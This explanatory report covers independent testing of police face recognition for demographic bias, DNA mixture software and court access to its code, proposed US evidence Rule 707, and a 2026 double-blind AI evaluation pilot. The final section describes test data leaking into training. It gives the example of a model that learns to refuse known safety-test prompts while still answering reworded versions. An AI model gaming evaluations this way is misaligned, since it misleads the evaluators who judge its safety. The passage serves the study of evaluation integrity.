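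An evaluator who tested only at a threshold of 0.90 would have found no false positives for any group. At 0.85, the differences between groups were too small to be statistically significant. At 0.80 they were significant, and Black women had false positives in about one search in ten.

At the highest threshold, 0.90, the software instead missed volunteers who were in the gallery: 13.1% of Black volunteers, 8.7% of White volunteers and 2.1% of Asian volunteers. A missed match usually doesn't harm the person in the photograph, but it can leave a crime unsolved.

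The size of the gap also depends on whether it is measured as a ratio or a difference. At 0.80 the rate for Black women was 9.9%, about 100 times the 0.1% for White women. At 0.70 it was about five times as high, because the rate for White women had risen to 14.9%, but the difference had grown from 10 percentage points to 57. The hundredfold figure is imprecise. The rate for White volunteers at 0.80 has a standard error as large as the rate itself, which suggests that it comes from a single false match. The 9.9% comes from 60 Black women, and the true figure could plausibly be between 5% and 15%. Even the low end of that range is far above the rate for White women.

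### The 2023 test of live cameras

The laboratory had seen the effect of the threshold in an earlier test of different software. *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023) tested NEC's NeoFace program, which the Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police used. One of its uses is live recognition, which compares people passing street cameras with a watchlist. Volunteers walked past police cameras in London and Cardiff during five real deployments in the summer of 2022. The laboratory later ran the video through the software with a watchlist of about 178,000 images.

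Police watchlists had never exceeded 10,000. Mansfield used a much larger one on purpose, because false matches on a normal list are so rare that 4,000 walks past the cameras would have produced almost none to study. The table shows how many volunteers had at least one false match at each threshold:

| Threshold | Sensitivity | Asian | Black | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.64 | 79% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
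| 0.62 | 82% | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 85% | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| 0.58 | 88% | 4 | 11 | 0 |
| 0.56 | 94% | 8 | 22 | 3 |

NEC's default threshold was 0.60 (vendors use different scales, so this is not the same as 0.60 on Cognitec's). At the default, Mansfield found no statistically significant imbalance and judged the system equitable. At 0.56, the imbalance was significant, with Black volunteers making up two thirds of the people falsely matched but only 29% of the walks.

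The result at 0.60 is weaker evidence of fairness than it sounds, because with only six people falsely matched, the test could have missed quite a large difference between groups. None of the six was White, although White volunteers made 45% of the walks. If false matches fell at random, that would happen only about 3% of the time (0.55^6 ≈ 0.03). This does not prove a difference, because the calculation singles out White volunteers after the fact.

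Mansfield recommended a threshold of 0.60 or above where possible. At that level, false alerts would be rare for everyone, about one in 6,000 passers-by with a watchlist of 10,000, so any difference between groups would affect few people. But this holds only if the police keep to the threshold. Big Brother Watch (2023), a civil liberties group, objected that the report confirmed the system's biases and left it to the police to choose settings that would reduce them.

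The same study also tested NeoFace on still photographs, the way police use the national database. The right person came first in every search, and the Office of the Police Chief Scientific Adviser's *Operational testing of facial recognition technology* reported that performance on this task did not vary between demographic groups. But the laboratory had scored those searches without a threshold and counted only whether the right person came first, so the result could not reveal a difference in false positives. Mansfield's data did contain such a difference. Of the 17 volunteers whose photographs scored 0.56 or more against a stranger, 11 were Black, four were Asian and two were White.

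### From the laboratory to police searches

The test photographs were better than most pictures of suspects. If one came out blurred or the volunteer's eyes were shut, the photographer generally took another. The volunteers' custody-style pictures were also taken over the same day or two as the rest, whereas a police database may hold a picture that is many years old. Mansfield acknowledged both limits and suggested degrading the images in a controlled way to see where recognition fails. The Cognitec test used the same good images, so its 99% sensitivity is weak evidence of how well the software would work on grainy CCTV.

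The gallery was also about a hundredth the size of the police database. Each extra image is another chance for a false match, and Mansfield assumed that the false positive rate grows in proportion to the size of the gallery as long as the rate stays low. Searches of the full database should therefore produce more false matches than the test did at the same threshold.

False matches would not increase equally for every group in the larger police database. According to figures cited by the National Physical Laboratory, Black women made up about 1% of arrests between 2020 and 2022 and White men 69%. If the database has a similar mix, it holds about six times as many images of Black women as the test gallery, but more than 400 times as many of White men. Most false matches are to people in the same group as the person in the photograph, so the gap in false match rates between groups may be narrower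 in real searches than in the test. A balanced gallery is the right way to compare how well the software distinguishes people within each group, but it can't be used to predict the error rates police will see.

A false match can harm the person in the database, who may become a suspect in a crime they had nothing to do with. The laboratory calculated who would be wrongly listed first if the suspects' photographs followed the mix of arrests and police used a threshold of 0.70. Black women would be 9% of those people, about nine times their share of arrests. White men would be 29%, less than half their share of arrests. This calculation also used the balanced gallery.

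### How the findings became public

The Home Office commissioned the test in the winter of 2023. Police chiefs learned in September 2024 that the software was more likely to suggest wrong matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 and under, according to internal documents reported by the journalists Wilding and Boffey in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, ordered a higher match threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. It reversed the decision a month later, after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. The share of searches that produced a potential match had fallen from 56% to 14%.

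The Home Office published the laboratory's report in December 2025, about 15 months after police chiefs heard of the problem. According to Wilding and Boffey, the Home Office's own tests in 2022, a year after a software upgrade, had already found more false positives for women than for men and differences between racial groups.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates the use of personal data, heard about the bias only about a week before the public did. Its deputy commissioner said in the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it was "disappointing that we had not previously been told about this", given the ICO's regular contact with the Home Office and the police. The elected commissioners who oversee police forces said that the absence of any known harm so far was "more by luck than design", according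 to DIGIT, a technology news site.

The police chiefs' documents said that the higher threshold significantly reduced the bias, but that "a once effective tactic" now gave results of limited benefit. Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Metropolitan Police's face recognition, replied that convenience was a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights.

The fall from 56% to 14% does not settle this argument because it measures potential matches, not correct ones. On the laboratory's clear photographs, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.85 lowered sensitivity by only 1.6 points and cut the false positive rate for Black women from 9.9% to 1.2%. Poor CCTV images probably score lower even when the match is right, so a higher threshold could make the police miss many more real suspects than the test suggests. The police could have checked this by following up a sample of the matches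 that disappeared and counting how many were correct. Wilding and Boffey do not mention such a check.

The Home Office's main defence is that people check every result and no decision rests on the software alone. It also says that police have reissued their guidance and that it has asked the police inspectorate to examine the matter. By November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the database, although nobody knows how many people officers had wrongly questioned. Human checks sometimes fail. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* reports at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States tied to face recognition errors. One of those arrested was eight months pregnant, although surveillance footage showed that the suspect was not pregnant.

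The Home Office's description of the results is harder to defend. It said that at the threshold police used, the software found the right person in over 99% of searches and was more likely to wrongly list people from some groups "in a limited set of circumstances". It would not tell Wilding and Boffey what that threshold was. In the laboratory's table, the rate of finding the right person reaches 99% only at thresholds of 0.80 and below, where Black women had false matches in 10% to 72% of searches. If the police threshold was in that range, those circumstances included ordinary searches for Black women.

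### The replacement and the new watchdog

The Home Office has since bought an algorithm from Idemia, a French company, and hired the same laboratory to test it on the same volunteers. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) reports that every correct match scored 3,981 or more and every wrong one 3,051 or less. At any threshold between those scores, the software made no mistakes, so its accuracy did not differ between groups.

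Outside that range, some differences returned. At a low threshold, where 2% of searches overall gave false positives, the rate was 3.8% for Black women and 1.1% for White women, but the laboratory found the differences too small to be significant. At a threshold of 0.80, Cognitec's software had a similar overall rate of 2.7% but a far larger gap. At a very high threshold, Idemia's software found 90.2% of Black women and 95.3% of Black men, a significant difference.

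The new software is clearly better than the old version on these photographs, but a perfect score means that the test was too easy to show where the software fails. By the rule of three, if none of 60 Black women had a false match, up to about 5% of Black women could still be prone to one. A search of 19 million images will turn up closer lookalikes than a search of 180,000, which could close the gap between the highest wrong score and the lowest right one. Blurred or old photographs would also narrow the gap by lowering the scores of correct matches. The Home Office needs to repeat the test with CCTV images and a larger gallery before it can know whether an error-free threshold exists in practice.

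In December 2025 the Home Office expected to start operational testing of the replacement in early 2026. In November 2026 it said in *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* that forces could adopt a new algorithm for these searches from 2027. It called the algorithm "proven to be highly accurate and without bias" but left out the condition about thresholds.

In the same announcement, the government promised an independent watchdog for police technology, which will advise on standards, scrutinise police use and make recommendations to ministers. If a force breaks the rules, the watchdog could in extreme cases seek a court injunction to stop the force from using the technology. The government also plans to make clear that police technology must undergo independent tests for bias by age, gender and race. The Cognitec software had undergone such a test, but police used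 it for more than a year before the public saw the results. The announcement sets no deadline for publishing test results and does not require forces to disclose their thresholds.

### Face recognition testing at NIST

In the United States, NIST tests face recognition continuously. A vendor can submit a new algorithm every four months as a compiled program, which NIST can run but not inspect. NIST runs it on government photographs that the vendor never sees. It publishes the results under the vendor's name, whereas the American test of eye-screening software allowed vendors to remain anonymous. No single customer commissions the NIST test, so no customer can delay an unfavorable result.

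NIST published its first large study of demographic differences in face recognition in December 2019. It tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people. In one-to-one comparisons, many algorithms had 10 to 100 times as many false positives for Asian and African American faces as for White ones, though some algorithms developed in Asia had no such gap between Asian and White faces. For one-to-many search, NIST used 1.6 million FBI mugshots and found higher false positive rates for African American women. The British laboratory later found the same kind of failure in Cognitec's software. But some algorithms did not have this problem, and the fairest were also among the most accurate. So years before they commissioned their own test, British officials had good reason to check whether their software was one of the better ones.

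Algorithms still differ widely. NIST's explanation of its results, updated in December 2025, describes one algorithm with a false positive rate about 200 times as high for East Asian women as for Eastern European women. For another algorithm, no group's rate was more than three times that of Eastern European women. The gallery had more than three times as many East Asian women as Eastern European women, which creates more chances for a false match but explains only a small part of the 200-fold gap.

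In August 2026, IDEMIA Public Security (2026), the vendor of the British replacement, announced that its algorithm had achieved top performance in NIST's latest one-to-many tests. A month later, a little-known American developer, TrueSight Laboratories, rose high on the same leaderboard, according to *New NIST FRTE 1:N results illustrate facial recognition accuracy's multidimensionality* (Singal, 2026). Policing Insight reports that the 16 leading algorithms all miss fewer than 1% of people at a false positive rate of 0.3%.

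A police force cannot assume that its own system performs as well as the algorithms NIST tests. NIST tests prototypes, not finished products, and the customer chooses the threshold and may keep old software for years. Grother, who led the 2019 study, lists outdated algorithms as a risk. Cognitec released version 5.5 in 2020 and had reached version 5.9 by the time the British results came out, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. NIST had recorded improvements in Cognitec's newer algorithms, but British police were still using the 2020 version, so the Home Office had to commission a separate test to learn how that version performed.

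## DNA mixture software tested for the courts

The Home Office could order a test of its face search software because it was the customer, but a defendant in a criminal trial has no contract with the company whose software the prosecution uses. If the company refuses access, the defendant has to ask a judge to order it.

American courts have faced requests for outside testing of programs that interpret mixtures of several people's DNA. Two of the best known are TrueAllele, from the Pittsburgh company Cybergenetics, and STRmix, from a New Zealand government institute. Both are statistical models whose developers specified how DNA testing works, rather than AI systems that learned it from examples. But they raise the same access question as AI, because the vendor controls who may examine a program whose results can help convict someone.

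### How the programs calculate a likelihood ratio

A DNA profile covers about 20 fixed positions, or *loci*. At each locus a person has two variants, called alleles, one from each parent. A laboratory copies the DNA millions of times, measures the lengths of the fragments, and plots them on a chart with a peak for each allele.

If only one person left the sample, the comparison is simple. Suppose a suspect has two alleles at one locus, with population frequencies of 10% and 20%. About 4% of people have that pair (2 × 0.1 × 0.2). Multiplying such figures across all the loci typically gives a chance of less than one in 10 billion that an unrelated person would match, according to a 2016 report by PCAST, the US President's council of science advisers.

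In a mixture, peaks from different people's DNA overlap, and copying errors add small false peaks beside the real ones. An allele may be missing because the sample contains too little of it (*drop-out*), or a stray fragment from elsewhere may add a peak (*drop-in*). Often nobody can be sure how many people contributed or which alleles came from the same person.

The analyst gives the program the peaks and usually an assumed number of contributors. The program tries many combinations of profiles and shares of the DNA, and gives most weight to those that would produce peaks like the ones on the chart. From these weights and the frequency of each allele in the population, it calculates a *likelihood ratio*:

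LR = (probability of these peaks if the suspect contributed) / (probability of these peaks if an unrelated person contributed instead)

A ratio above 1 supports the view that the suspect contributed, and a ratio below 1 supports the opposite.

In *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021), the Appellate Division of New Jersey's Superior Court misread the likelihood ratio as comparing the probability that the suspect was a contributor with the probability that someone else was. The ratio actually compares how probable the observed peaks are if the suspect contributed with how probable they are if someone else did. Suppose 10,001 people were equally likely to have left the DNA before the test, and the ratio for one of them is 1,000. The odds that this person left it rise from 1 to 10,000 to 1 to 10, which is a probability of only about 9%.

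The ratio also depends on how often the program expects alleles to drop out. Take a sample from one person that shows a single allele at a locus, when the suspect has that allele and another one. If the suspect left the sample, the other allele must have dropped out. If someone else did, that person may have two copies of the visible allele, or one copy and a different allele that dropped out. Let *p* be the frequency of the visible allele and *d* the chance that any one copy drops out. Ignoring drop-in, the ratio is:

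LR = *d*(1 − *d*) / [*p*²(1 − *d*²) + 2*p*(1 − *p*)*d*(1 − *d*)]

With *p* at 10%, it comes to:

| Chance of drop-out | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|
| 50% | 4.8 |
| 10% | 3.4 |
| 1% | 0.84 |
| 0.1% | 0.10 |

The same peak supports the prosecution if drop-out is common and the defence if it is rare. Real programs also use the heights of the peaks, but they still need a model of drop-out, and an error in that model would distort the result at every locus where an allele might be missing.

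### What makes a mixture difficult

The amount of DNA works like a sample size. Cybergenetics' *PCAST handout* describes about one nanogram as abundant and less than 200 picograms as low. A human cell holds about 6.6 picograms, so these amounts correspond to about 150 and 30 cells. Someone who contributed 20% of a 200-picogram sample accounts for about six cells, and someone who contributed 5% accounts for one or two. With so few copies of each allele, whether an allele produces a peak depends largely on chance.

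Drop-out is a form of missing data and, like the blanks in hospital records, it is not random. It mostly affects DNA from the people who left the least and, in decayed samples, the longer fragments.

Each additional contributor makes the peaks harder to separate. A person has up to two different alleles at a locus, but contributors usually share some, so a mixture from four people can look like one from three. If the analyst enters three contributors, the program has to fit the peaks to too few people.

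An evaluator can vary all of these conditions by mixing DNA from known volunteers, then diluting the mixture or reducing one person's share. Since the evaluator knows who contributed, the reference standard is as reliable as in the face search test.

Evaluators can also check the ratios without seeing any code. A ratio of at least 1,000 means that the result is at least 1,000 times as probable if the suspect contributed as if not. A contributor's chance of getting such a ratio can't exceed 1, so if the ratios are correct, a non-contributor's chance can't exceed 1 in 1,000. To test this, an evaluator can compare a known mixture with a million computer-generated profiles of non-contributors. If many more than 1,000 of them get a ratio of at least 1,000, the program is overstating the evidence.

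### What PCAST accepted

PCAST held that only tests on samples with known answers can establish that a forensic method is valid. The tests must measure both the false positive rate and sensitivity. The people who run or oversee them should have no stake in the outcome, and several separate groups should reach similar results.

By that standard, PCAST accepted DNA analysis of samples from one person, and of simple mixtures such as those from two people when the analyst already knows one of them. For more complex mixtures, the DC Department of Forensic Sciences' *SAB Statement in Response to PCAST Report* quotes PCAST's narrower finding that published evidence supported some programs on mixtures of three people if the smallest contributor supplied at least 20% of the DNA. The sample also had to contain at least the minimum amount of DNA that the program required.

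A suspect who supplied 5% of a three-person mixture fell outside that range, as did anyone in a four-person mixture. The programs may have been right about such samples, but published tests had not yet shown it. In a later addendum, PCAST treated a sample's complexity as part of what defines a method, so good results on easy mixtures do not validate a program for hard ones.

PCAST also noted that developers had done most of the published testing, and it called for tests by groups that had not built the software. It wanted them to check whether the method was sound and whether the program carried it out correctly.

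STRmix's developers agreed with PCAST that such programs were a major improvement on purely subjective interpretation. In a later update, they responded to the limits PCAST saw in the evidence of validity, mainly with a compilation of tests by 31 laboratories on 2,825 mixtures of three to six people. The likelihood ratios became less decisive, for both contributors and non-contributors, as the amount of a person's DNA fell or the number of people rose. A sound program should behave that way because such data are less informative.

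The compilation included mixtures of DNA from well over three people and used many laboratories' own equipment, which answers part of PCAST's complaint. But the laboratories already used STRmix or were preparing to, and its developers took part in the analysis. An outsider would need the underlying results to check the conclusions.

In 2021 NIST searched the field for public data on the reliability of DNA mixture interpretation methods and published a draft review. It concluded that there was too little for an external, independent assessment (Press, 2021, *Review of DNA mixture interpretation methods helps assess reliability*). Laboratories must validate a program before they use it on real cases, but they often keep the results in their own files.

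NIST received 63 sets of comments on the draft, almost 450 pages in all, and added newer studies before publishing the final version in December 2024. *DNA Mixture Interpretation* (Butler, Iyer and colleagues, 2024) covers 20 published comparisons of programs and lists problems with the information available. It also discusses testing programs on samples that resemble the case at hand, and the data that independent assessors would need.

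### Two programs and one weak sample

A defendant in a federal drug possession case in California asked for DNA tests on two drug packages, according to *Commentary on* (2024), a letter from Cybergenetics' co-founder Mark Perlin and others. In *Uncertainty in probabilistic genotyping of low template DNA*, Thompson (2023) compared the STRmix and TrueAllele results for one of the packages.

Both programs favoured the hypothesis that he had not contributed. STRmix gave a ratio of 24 in favour of that hypothesis, while TrueAllele gave ratios between 1.2 million and 16.7 million, depending on which population's allele frequencies it used. TrueAllele's lowest ratio was 50,000 times STRmix's.

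Small differences at each locus can produce such a gap because the programs multiply the ratios from all the loci. Over 20 loci, an average ratio of 1.17 per locus gives a total of about 24, while an average of 2 gives about a million.

Thompson went through the profile locus by locus and traced the gap to several modelling choices. The programs used different parameters and methods, set different thresholds for treating a peak as real, and estimated different shares of the DNA for the people in the mixture. TrueAllele also used an ad hoc procedure at some loci. Thompson concluded that such results rest on "a lattice of contestable assumptions".

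Cybergenetics blamed the input data for the difference between the two programs' results. In *TrueAllele® Featured On Dateline Episode in Bucket Hat Case*, the company explains that TrueAllele can use all the peaks, while STRmix ignores those below a certain height. Citing its own poster, it adds that STRmix's results became more exclusionary when the program received more of the peak data. STRmix's side published a letter by Kalafut, Curran and colleagues (2024) in *Commentary On* that disputes five of Thompson's points, and Thompson replied.

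The explanation about input is plausible, so the gap does not prove a fault in either program's calculations. But a person still chose how tall a peak must be before STRmix counts it, and a jury that heard only one of the two figures would not learn how much depended on that choice. An analyst could run a case at several thresholds to show the effect, as Thompson suggests. That would help only if the analyst also had grounds, independent of the resulting ratio, for deciding whether the faint peaks were real alleles or noise.

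Neither side can use this case to prove that its figure is right, because nobody knows for certain who handled the packages. Thompson therefore calls for tests on samples of known origin that closely resemble the evidence.

Even those tests could not confirm a figure as extreme as 1.2 million. If the figure is right, a true contributor should get an exclusion that strong at most once in 1.2 million comparisons, and each comparison needs a real laboratory sample. The 2,825 mixtures in the STRmix compilation allow at most about 17,000 comparisons with a true contributor. If none had produced a strong false exclusion, the rule of three would show only that such errors occur less than about once in 5,600 comparisons, and any claim of a lower rate would rely on the model.

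### Access by court order

The *Pickett* case began with a shooting in Jersey City in April 2017 that killed one person and wounded a ten-year-old girl. Police recovered a revolver and a ski mask along the route Corey Pickett took as he fled. Analysts using traditional methods linked Pickett to DNA on the mask but could not interpret the samples from the gun. The prosecution sent the data to Cybergenetics, whose TrueAllele software identified Pickett as a source of the DNA on the revolver.

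New Jersey courts had not yet accepted TrueAllele, so the judge held a *Frye hearing* to decide whether scientists in the relevant field generally accepted the method. Perlin testified for two days. Before cross-examining him, the defence asked for the program's source code (the instructions that programmers write) and records of its development and known bugs.

Perlin replied that more than 30 validation studies and publications already covered the program, but he did not mention that he or other Cybergenetics staff had taken part in some of them. Upturn, a non-profit group supporting the defence, pointed out that the version used in Pickett's case was newer than every study cited.

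Cybergenetics offered to let a defence expert inspect the code under supervision and on video. The expert could take notes only by hand and would owe an automatic $1 million for any breach. The terms also barred anyone with a commercial, research or employment interest in a competing product. The defence's draft excluded people with a commercial or employment interest, but not those with a research interest. Excluding that last group might have kept out many of the academics best able to judge the code.

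TrueAllele has about 170,000 lines of code, and Perlin estimated that reading it all at ten lines an hour would take about eight and a half years. He used this estimate to argue against requesting the code, but the code's length also made the terms of access important. Nathaniel Adams, the defence's systems engineer, objected that he could not run the code or consult other experts by email. A reviewer with only a notepad has to choose which pages to read, because they cannot search the code or run parts of it as they could with ordinary software tools.

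The trial judge refused the defence's request, but the Appellate Division reversed in February 2021. It held that a defendant who shows a particular need for the source code and development records of novel DNA software can get them under a protective order. Judges must weigh whether the request has a rational basis, how specific it is, how to protect the company's secrets, and any other relevant facts. The ruling concerned access before a *Frye* hearing and did not decide whether TrueAllele was reliable.

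The judges relied heavily on the history of the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST), a program that New York City's medical examiner had developed. Prosecutors had used its results in thousands of cases. When Adams obtained the code through a federal case, he found coding errors and saw that the program did not follow the method described in its validation studies. One undisclosed step dropped data from certain loci before the program calculated the ratio.

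Suppose 19 loci together give a ratio of 100 in favour of the suspect's presence, and the twentieth gives 0.01. The full result is 1, which favours neither side. If the program drops the twentieth locus, it reports 100. Dropping a locus that supports the prosecution would instead help the defendant. In either case, neither side would know that the program had dropped a locus.

The judges also wrote that a forced release of STRmix's code in 2015 had led analysts to find errors. STRmix (2021) replied within two weeks that the supporting briefs had made some incorrect statements about it. In a later case, the State of New Jersey accused a defence expert of misquoting a newspaper article to suggest that code review had exposed catastrophic errors in STRmix. FST is therefore the stronger example of what a reviewer can find.

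### Reading the code and running the program

In that later case, prosecutors argued that the many tests of STRmix on samples with known answers were enough to show that the program works, and complained that most of the defence experts had never tried it. The *Pickett* judges, by contrast, thought access to the code was essential for testing whether TrueAllele works as intended.

Each side was partly right, because running a program and reading its code catch different faults. Code without bugs can still use a poor estimate of how often alleles drop out, which only comparison with real samples will reveal. But tests cover only the software version and the kinds of sample that the evaluator tried. A step in the code that affects a few unusual loci might barely change the average test result but still decide an individual case.

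An evaluator could have caught FST's hidden step without the code by changing the peaks at one locus and seeing that the ratio stayed the same. But the evaluator would have had to suspect the step and try the right kind of locus. Adams learned where to look by reading the code. Running the program on samples that trigger the step can then show how much it changes the ratios.

Outsiders can run TrueAllele much more easily than they can read its source code. Perlin said that Cybergenetics lets people test the program online without buying it, and that outsiders can review its methods and test results. This partly answers the complaint about secrecy, and a defence team that wants error rates should test the program this way. But the program runs in the cloud, so evaluators may have to send their samples' data to the vendor.

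A court order also helps only the defendant who asks for it. Pickett had an expert, a public defender willing to appeal and support from several outside organisations. Someone who pleads guilty before any hearing gets none of this. A protective order may also prevent the next defendant from seeing what the first one's expert found.

### Proposed federal rule 707

Federal Rule of Evidence 702 already requires expert witnesses to use reliable methods and apply them reliably, including when they rely on software. It therefore covers the usual DNA case, in which an analyst presents the software's likelihood ratio and answers questions about it. The rule does not apply when software output is presented without an expert, such as when an officer reports the result of a face search they ran but does not know how the system works.

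To close that gap, the federal judiciary's evidence committee proposed Rule 707, which would apply the same standards to "machine-generated" evidence offered without an expert. It published the draft for comment in August 2025. Some commenters saw no problem to solve yet, but the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association said such evidence was already appearing, especially in criminal cases. Most commenters thought the term "machine-generated" was too broad (Furman, 2026, *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*).

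Some commenters wanted to require an expert every time, while others thought unbiased outside validation tests could be enough without one. The committee's redraft of May 2026 ordinarily requires an expert but lets a court accept other proof in exceptional circumstances. That seems sensible, because someone has to explain whether the test fits the evidence. A good average result means little if the test used clear three-person mixtures and the case involves a faint four-person one.

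The redraft also replaced "machine-generated" with "artificial intelligence". In its draft note, the committee describes artificial intelligence as using a computer to make predictions or draw inferences from existing data, which could include DNA software. The redrafted rule would require notice to the other side but would not give that side a right to test the system, so defendants would still need orders like the one in *Pickett*.

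As of December 2026, Rule 707 is not in force. The committee declined to send it forward in May, and Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was at least three years from taking effect. PRIA's *Evidence Rules Advisors Schedule Boston October Gathering* reported that the committee had scheduled its next meeting for 15 October in Boston. LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* describes a symposium the committee planned for that month on whether the rule was needed. By early November, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reported that officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project.

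*Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Solum, 2026) summarises a different solution, proposed by the law professor Jeffrey Bellin. Courts generally bar witnesses from repeating what another person told them, and Bellin would apply this hearsay rule and its exceptions to AI output. The committee had thought hearsay a poor fit because the usual remedy is to cross-examine whoever made the statement, which is impossible with a program.

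## A Google model tested on prompts Google could not see

An outside evaluator who runs TrueAllele in the cloud may have to send the vendor the samples' data. People who test chatbots through a vendor's interface have a similar problem, because they have to send the test questions themselves. The questions reach the vendor's computers as readable text, and the vendor could keep them and train its next model on them. For the evaluators to run the model on their own machine instead, the vendor has to give them the model's *weights*, the numbers that training produced. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model for free or try to remove its safeguards.

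Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, call this a mutual privacy problem, in which each side needs something the other wants to keep private. Evaluators may need to know how a model works or which version they are testing. Vendors want assurance that evaluators are staying within agreed limits, but the easiest way to check is to watch them, which reveals the test. Bucknall and colleagues found that most proposed solutions protected only the vendor. Evaluators had little bargaining power because vendors took part voluntarily.

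In August 2026, Google and four partners announced a test meant to protect both the evaluator and the vendor. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes how a Google model answered outsiders' secret prompts inside locked hardware. "Double-blind" here means that the evaluator cannot see the model's weights and the vendor cannot see the prompts.

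### What leaked questions do to a score

Suppose a model can answer 60% of a certain kind of question, and its training data included 200 of the 1,000 questions in a benchmark. If it remembers the answers to all 200, it will score 68% (0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 100%), although it is no better at new questions. A model trained on the exact prompts in a safety test might learn to refuse them but still answer the same requests when they are reworded.

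The pilot's technical report, *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026), cites two studies of test data leaking into training. Xu and others (2024) found strong evidence that about half of the 31 models they examined had been trained on leaked test data. Schaeffer and others (2026) found that leaks raise scores, and that the effect grows with the amount of leaked material and the size of the model. *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* (Truong, Wang and colleagues) reports that GPT-4 solved all ten older problems from the programming site Codeforces but none of ten recent ones. The gap is too large to be due to chance, though the recent problems may also have been harder.

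Many leaks come from testing itself. *TRUCE* (Rajore, Chandran and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey in which 42% of the research papers reviewed may have exposed test items to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, because the researchers used interfaces whose terms did not rule out training on users' conversations. The survey counted about 4.7 million exposed items from 263 benchmarks. OpenAI could have trained on these items, but nobody outside the company knows how many it used.

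Isaac and colleagues, who work at Google, say that strict contracts and vendors' promises not to log prompts have long kept outsiders' prompts confidential. But evaluators have no obvious way to check that a vendor has kept its promise, and an honest vendor could still copy a log into its training data by mistake. According to Bucknall and colleagues, that is why the makers of the reasoning test ARC-AGI ran OpenAI's o3 model only on a "semi-private" set of questions and kept a fully private set away from commercial interfaces.

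Revealing the questions during a test is less of a problem for school exams. Truong and colleagues point out that a student who takes the SAT, the American college entrance test, will remember only a little of it. When an AI system is tested through its vendor's interface, that interface receives every question in full.

### How a secure enclave works

A *secure enclave* is a hardware-protected part of a computer that hides its contents even from the machine's operator. Companies developed enclaves for customers who rent computers in the cloud. Without one, a cloud provider could read the customer's data, or run a different program from the one the customer asked for and send back false results.

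The protection starts in the factory, where the manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip. The chip uses them to derive a private key and a matching public key. It signs messages with the private key, and anyone can check the signature with the public key. The manufacturer also publishes certificates confirming that each public key belongs to a genuine chip. As long as the secret numbers stay secret, a valid signature must have come from a genuine chip.

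The chip creates a separate, temporary key when the enclave starts, uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory, and destroys it when the enclave stops. Software inside the enclave encrypts anything that goes to disk. An engineer who removed the memory or the disk would find only encrypted data.

Encryption doesn't protect the data if the program inside the enclave sends it to someone else, so the data's owner also needs to know which software is running. As each layer of software loads, the layer below it computes a *hash*, a short fingerprint that changes if even one bit of the software changes. The hardware then issues a signed report of all the fingerprints, called an *attestation*.

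A fingerprint shows that the software hasn't changed, but not what it does. Developers can solve this with *reproducible builds*. They publish source code that always compiles into exactly the same file, so anyone can compile it and compare fingerprints. If the operator has swapped in different software, one honest person making this comparison can expose the swap.

Before releasing any data, each participant checks the signature and compares the fingerprints with the expected ones. Participants also send the enclave a random number, which has to appear in the signed report, so nobody can fool them with an old report. The report includes a public key that the enclave made when it started. Participants use this key to set up an encrypted connection that only this enclave can read.

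This setup still requires some trust, because the lowest layers of software belong to the chip's manufacturer and outsiders cannot inspect or rebuild them. According to Trask and colleagues, the cloud provider and the manufacturer would have to collude to break the guarantee.

### The seven steps of a double-blind evaluation

An ordinary enclave protects one customer from a cloud provider, but a double-blind evaluation also has to protect two users from each other. Computer scientists illustrate this with two millionaires who want to know who is richer without revealing their bank balances. They could agree on a short program that takes both balances, names the richer person and deletes everything. Each would check the enclave's fingerprint and then submit their balance.

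This works because both millionaires can read the whole program. An AI vendor may not want to show anyone the code that runs its model, and an evaluator may want to hide its scoring method. But hidden code from either side might copy the other's prompts or weights and send them out.

Trask and colleagues handle this with an *allow-list*. Even secret code consists mostly of elementary operations, such as adding two tables of numbers, that come from public software libraries. A participant can hide lines of code from the other side if an automatic checker confirms that those lines use only operations on an agreed list, none of which can send data out of the enclave.

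PySyft, open-source software from the nonprofit OpenMined, manages the process in seven steps:

1. The vendor prepares its weights and code, the evaluator prepares its prompts and scoring code, and they agree to go ahead.
2. One of them starts an enclave, usually on a rented cloud machine, and pays for it. That side can switch the enclave off but gets no other special powers.
3. Both sides ask the enclave for its attestation and check it.
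4. If their programs have to fit together closely, each side uploads a mock version of its model or prompts. The other side can then write and test its code without seeing the real thing. They can skip this step if the model uses a standard interface.
5. Both sides upload their real material and their code, with any secret lines blacked out.
6. Each side reviews the other's code, along with proof that the hidden lines keep to the allow-list, and approves or rejects it.
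7. Once both have approved, the enclave runs the code and releases the result to one side or both, as they agreed beforehand.

### The 2026 pilot

Google supplied Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a model whose weights it does not publish, and two organisations tested it.

The first was AVERI, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute. Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's head of policy, founded it to develop standards for AI audits, according to *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI*. AVERI used prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the AI measurement group MLCommons. The prompts belonged to a reserve set that no model had ever processed, and were written to elicit hate speech, content about self-harm, or help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks or violent crime. AVERI encrypted the prompts, decrypted the model's responses, and had its own staff score them. Members of AVERI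 had sat on the working groups that wrote the benchmark's definitions of harm, but MLCommons did not share the prompts widely within those groups.

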